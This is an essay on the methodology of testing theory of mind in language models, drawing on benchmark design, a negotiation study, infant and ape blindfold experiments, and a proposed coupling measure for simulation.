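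Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare testing for mental-state attribution to testing for multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table can match people on every problem in the table without multiplying anything. If its owner adds the correct answer to the table each time the program gets a problem wrong, its score will rise but its method will stay the same. Something similar can happen when a company keeps updating a model on the questions testers send it, so they recommend testing open models that nobody changes between tests.

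They also describe a stronger claim, that a model computes as people do and that this computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions. But if people mostly simulate, a machine could have such a theory without computing as they do. Since nobody has settled how people attribute mental states, a tester is better off naming the particular process a model uses, such as predicting others' choices by making the same decisions itself, than claiming that the process is human.

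### When only the answers matter

One could object that only performance in use matters. People rely on a good salesman's judgement of customers without knowing how he forms it, and researchers can measure a model's accuracy much more easily than they can identify its method. If the café owner checks a model's predictions against a thousand of her customers and then uses it with the same sort of customers, she can learn almost everything she needs to know from its record.

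This is right as long as neither the customers nor the model changes. But she can't test every kind of customer in advance. If she knew that the model predicted people by working out what it would do, she would know to check it on customers whose reactions differ most from its own. The model's developer may also train it to spend less when it orders supplies. If it uses its own choices to predict other people's, it will then predict that customers will spend less too, and perhaps nobody will think to check those predictions again. A model with separate information about customers wouldn't have this problem.

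Whether a test question is useful depends on what the tester wants to learn. Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that developers may want the strictest tests for a product that could harm its users. If such a product loses track of who knows what in a room of twelve people, it has failed, whatever the cause. A psychologist would learn little about how the model understands minds from the same mistake, because the model may only have lost track of the story.

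### What a score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers had in mind. It may have construct validity for children but not for machines. To find out whether a child recognises herself, psychologists put a red mark on her forehead and see whether she touches it when she looks in a mirror. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, but this doesn't make the test invalid for children.

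*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favours an approach from psychology in which researchers state how an ability should relate to other abilities, then check whether test scores fit that pattern. For example, if a test measures a model's understanding of belief, models that do well on it should also be good at predicting what people with those beliefs will do. GPT-4o did far better on questions about what Mary knows about the mouldy chips than on questions about what she will do, which suggests that the two kinds of question don't measure a single ability.

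*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites evidence that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating mental states as people do, and concludes that the benchmarks are unsuitable for investigating true machine theory of mind. This is a good reason not to use them to identify how a model reaches its answers, but they could still show whether those answers match people's.

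Even a model that has never seen a question can get it right for the wrong reason. In an example from Hu, Sosa and Ullman, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. A tester can check for this by swapping the two rooms in the story.

A model can also fail altered questions for reasons other than poor mental-state attribution. To answer the question about the transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", a model has to know what transparent plastic is and work out that Sam can see through it. People also do worse on altered stories like this one, though not as badly as the models in the same study. If a tester adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, readers may wonder why the story mentions it and conclude that Sam must rely on the label. Hu, Sosa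 and Ullman therefore recommend testing such extra demands separately and giving the same questions to people.

### Matching the design to the claim

| Design | What it is good for testing | What a pass supports | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stories with true-belief controls | whether the model answers as people do | its answers don't depend on familiar wording | people fail too, or the change adds another difficulty |
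| Two tasks with the same logic | whether it uses one process for different subjects | abstract principles, or consistent choices of its own | the tasks differ in a way that matters |
| Targets with invented psychologies | whether it stays reliable on new targets | it can use information about an unfamiliar mind | it can't follow the rule, even about an object |
| Its own choices paired with its predictions | whether it predicts others by choosing for itself | simulation, or a theory that others are like it | it simulates but adjusts for the target |
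| Internal interventions | whether it uses a certain component or pattern | the component affects its answers | the change was too small or in the wrong place |
| Interactive tasks | whether it uses what it can infer | it takes account of others without a prompt | it is bad at the task for other reasons |

Tasks with the same logic work best when the tester can say in advance what should stay the same. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend a benchmark called AGENT for this. A tester might first show a model an agent saving effort by crossing a pit on a bridge instead of walking around it. The tester then checks whether the model predicts that an agent will also save effort by going through a hole in a barrier rather than around it. In ContainerWorld and MovieWorld, by contrast, it was unclear whether a long wait should count for as much as a short walk.

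A test of whether a model can reason about an invented psychology could describe a robot barista at Noor's café. Whenever the doorbell rings, the robot forgets what is in every container and assumes they all hold almond milk. The robot fills a pitcher with oat milk, the bell rings, and nobody touches the pitcher. The robot now believes the pitcher contains almond milk. A model that relied on how human memory works, or on the usual pattern of such stories, would answer "oat" when asked what the robot believes is in the pitcher.

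The tester should also ask about something without a mind, such as a label printer that switches from "oat" to "almond" whenever the bell rings. If the model is right about the printer but wrong about the robot, its expectations about people have probably interfered. If it is right about both, it can follow a rule stated in the story. The café owner also needs to know whether the model would detect an unusual customer without being given such a rule. She could test this by showing it the customer's behavior, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they trained ToMnet on agents that were blind or had no memory.

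Internal interventions need controls as well, such as the third-person story missing from Aoki and Kawahara's experiment.

### Tests in which the model has to act

Wagner and colleagues argue that most test questions make it obvious that beliefs matter. To support this, they asked models how many levels of belief each question in two popular benchmarks involved, and GPT-4o was almost always right. They want tests in which the model takes part in an interaction and has to decide for itself whether to think about anyone's beliefs.

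*Doing Things with Words* takes a step in this direction with 200 simulations. In one, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know about the handle, and each knows that the other does, it is probably a real question about whether the window can still be opened. GPT-4o mini, playing the listener in November 2024, often chose an action that didn't fit what the two characters knew. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* adds situations in which the model itself may not know something that others do, and varies whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent.

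When a model acts badly in such a test, it may have misjudged the other person, or it may have judged correctly and planned badly. The negotiation study by Li and colleagues, published in September 2026, measures both judgment and planning. Two models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job, with five possible outcomes for each issue. Each model has a private table showing how many points it gets for each outcome. On one of the issues, the same outcome is best for both models. Because Li and colleagues wrote the tables, they could work out the best possible deals and compare each model's beliefs about its partner with the partner's actual table.

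The study ran 160 negotiations, using 40 scenarios and models from two families. The models reached agreement 96 per cent of the time, but on average they lost 20.5 per cent of the points they could have earned between them. In 77 per cent of deals, they missed the best outcome on the issue where they wanted the same thing, compared with 75 per cent for deals picked at random from those both sides would accept. These failures were not apparent from the conversations, which were polite and fluent.

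Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a single model 2,880 questions, changing one thing at a time. The table shows how often the model correctly identified a negotiator's top priority. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| What the reader received | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The transcript, as one of the negotiators | 51 |
| The transcript, as an outsider | 54 |
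| As an outsider with the same payoffs as the negotiator in question | 67 |
| As an outsider with reversed payoffs | 52 |
| The negotiator's messages in an assertive tone | 53 |
| The negotiator's messages in an accommodating tone | 47 |
| The negotiator described as senior, or as junior | 53 for both |

Li and colleagues attribute the 15-point difference between matching and reversed payoffs to egocentric projection, which they call "the specific failure mode". A simple calculation suggests that they overstate its role. Suppose the reader names its own top priority in some share of cases and works from the transcript in the rest. Projection always gives the right answer with matching payoffs and the wrong one with reversed payoffs, so that share must be 15 per cent. The reader must then be right in about 61 per cent of the other cases. Projection would therefore account for at most 15 of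 the 48 percentage points of error with reversed payoffs, and most of the reader's mistakes would come from misreading the transcript.

Li and colleagues could have checked whether the reader was merely copying from the table in its prompt by including a table that belonged to someone unconnected with the negotiation. If that table had shifted the answers just as much, the reader would have been responding to whatever numbers its prompt contained.

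Li and colleagues also asked the reader, in the role of each negotiator, what the partner believed about that negotiator's priorities. The reader was right 72.5 per cent of the time, although the partner's belief was itself correct only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models track the conversation better than they track the speakers' minds. But correctly attributing a false belief is exactly what a false-belief task requires. The score may overstate this ability, though, because one model answered all the questions. When it predicted the partner's belief, it was predicting its own answer to another question about the same transcript. Using a second model as the reader would show how much of the accuracy came from this.

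The most useful part of the study for the café owner is its advice to report accuracy separately for people whose preferences match the model's and people whose preferences don't. A single average could hide the fact that the model does well only with the first group.

### Learning about a blindfold by wearing it

Psychologists who study infants and apes have long had to distinguish mental-state attribution from responses to surface cues. An ape that looks where an actor last saw an object may be attributing a belief to him, or it may be following the rule that people search where they last saw things. In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which the subject first looks through unfamiliar goggles, then sees someone else wearing them. Some goggles are see-through and others are opaque, but they don't reveal this from the outside, so the subject has to use its own experience of wearing them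 to judge whether the other person can see.

Meltzoff and Brooks (*Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, 2008) ran such a test with 72 infants aged 18 months. One group played with a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that they could see through when it covered their eyes. Another group played with an ordinary blindfold, and a third played with the cloth only while it lay on the table. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two toys, four times in all. Infants gained a point each time they looked at the toy the adult had turned towards and lost one if they looked at the other. The trick group averaged 1.04 points, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary group and 0.33 for the third.

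Infants of 12 months usually follow a blindfolded adult's gaze, as if she could still see. In a second experiment, infants who had learned that a blindfold blocked their own view followed her gaze less, averaging 0.12 points compared with 0.69 for infants whose blindfold had a window cut in it. Experience changed infants' expectations in both directions. All the infants saw the adult do the same things, so her behaviour can't explain the differences between the groups.

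Atsushi Senju and colleagues extended the test to false beliefs. Eighteen-month-olds watched a film in which an actor put on a blindfold before someone removed an object from its hiding place. Infants who had themselves worn an opaque blindfold looked towards the place where she would wrongly search for the object, while those who had worn a see-through trick blindfold did not. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), adapted this for 47 apes by replacing the blindfold with a cloth barrier that an actor hid behind. Apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object. But their first looks did not differ from those of apes that had found it see-through, and 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box.

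Senju's test depends on infants looking ahead to where someone will reach. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the original version of that method with 160 two-year-olds and found no evidence that they looked ahead at all. This weakens Senju's results and the apes' results, but not those of Meltzoff and Brooks, who measured something else.

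The design rules out many surface cues, but it does not separate simulation from theory. An infant may imagine being behind the blindfold, or she may apply something like the law of sight to the adult, having learned that people can see through this cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks discuss several such possibilities and suggest a control in which infants learn about the blindfold only by watching someone else wear it and either fumble for objects or handle them easily. If infants learn just as much this way, their own experience has no special role.

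The tester must also check what the subject has learned, as a study of dogs shows. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024), dogs explored two tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen. When the experimenter later disappeared behind the tunnels and made chopping noises, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see through. Yet they followed her gaze no more often through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. They had learned about the screens but had not used that knowledge to work out what she could see.

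Engineers have already drawn on the blindfold experiments. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* models Meltzoff and Brooks's results, and *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* adapts Senju's task to check a model of how the brain attributes beliefs. In both cases, the researchers designed the mechanism themselves. A language model would be a more interesting subject because nobody knows in advance how it will answer.

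Suppose two copies of a language model work as agents in a text-only café that has a new kind of partition called a dax. When the first copy goes behind the dax, it still receives messages about what happens in the room, but the second copy doesn't. Both then read a story in which Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and goes behind a dax, and her coworker silently replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The first copy should answer that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk, and the second that she believes it contains oat milk. Cues in the story can't explain the difference, since both copies read the same words.

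If a copy gives the wrong answer, the tester needs to find out where it went wrong. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, which reports a null result with adults, lists the steps in the task. The subject has to recognise the blindfold, remember its own experience, apply that experience to the other person, work out what she can see, and infer her belief. The tester could begin by asking each copy what it would know about the room from behind a dax.

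A third copy could read another agent's records of working behind the dax. If it did as well as the others, information about the dax would be enough, and the test would provide no evidence of simulation. This comparison would mean little if the other copies' experience were still in their prompts, because they would also be reading text, even if it described what happened to "you". The tester should therefore provide the experience through training and remove the text before asking about Noor.

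### From 30 to 70 per cent

The same idea works for choices. In this invented example, a tester offers a model a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and the model gambles 30 per cent of the time. She then describes Dana, a 40-year-old nurse, and asks what Dana would choose. The model predicts that Dana would gamble 40 per cent of the time. The tester fine-tunes the model until it gambles 70 per cent of the time and asks about Dana again, and the model now predicts 60 per cent.

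The coupling is the change in the prediction divided by the change in the model's own choices:

coupling = (60 − 40) / (70 − 30) = 0.5

The coupling would be 1 if the model predicted Dana's choices by making the choices itself, and 0 if it used separate information about people like Dana. Surface cues could produce any value in between, depending on how closely the questions about Dana resemble the training examples.

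A coupling of 0.5 fits a mixture of simulation and stored information. Suppose the model has stored information that people like Dana gamble 50 per cent of the time, and gives this the same weight as its own choice. It would predict 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40 per cent before training and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 per cent afterwards. But a theory that other people are like the model would give the same figures, just as a theory of this kind could explain the predictions of the students who were asked to wear the "Repent" sign. The tester would need controls to separate simulation from this explanation and several others.

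| What else could have changed the prediction | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model now answers "gamble" to everything | Ask about a machine that always takes the sure sum. The prediction should stay at 0. |
| It now thinks that gambles pay off more often | Ask it how often each gamble pays. |
| It now thinks that people in general take more risks | Tell it how often people like Dana really gamble, and see whether the shift remains. |
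| It assumes that others are like itself | Tell an untrained copy that it gambles 70 per cent of the time, and see whether its prediction rises too. |
| Any fine-tuning would have disturbed its predictions | Train another copy on unrelated choices. |

If the prediction for Dana also rises from 40 to 45 per cent in the copy trained on unrelated choices, the risk training accounts for only 15 of the 20 percentage points, and the coupling falls to about 0.38.

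The tester could also ask the trained model how often it gambles. If it still says 30 per cent, theorising that others are like itself would give it no reason to predict that Dana will gamble more, but simulating Dana would. Its report could well differ from its behaviour in this way, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour were poor guides to what they did.

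The training should be feasible. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. On choices not seen in training, the model's measured risk aversion was 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045, and 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001. Prompting a model to like risk is less promising. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found prompts ineffective, while fine-tuning reliably changed models' choices. A prompt would also leave words about risk in the model's context when it answered the question about Dana.

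The tester would need a lot of questions. With 100 independent answers for each of the four percentages, the uncertainty range around a coupling of 0.5 would be about 0.1 to 0.9. With 1,000, it would be about 0.4 to 0.6. She should also look at the questions one by one, because an average of 0.5 could hide a full shift on half of them and none on the rest. For instance, the model might be simulating Dana when the sums are small and relying on what it has read about nurses' savings when the sums are large.
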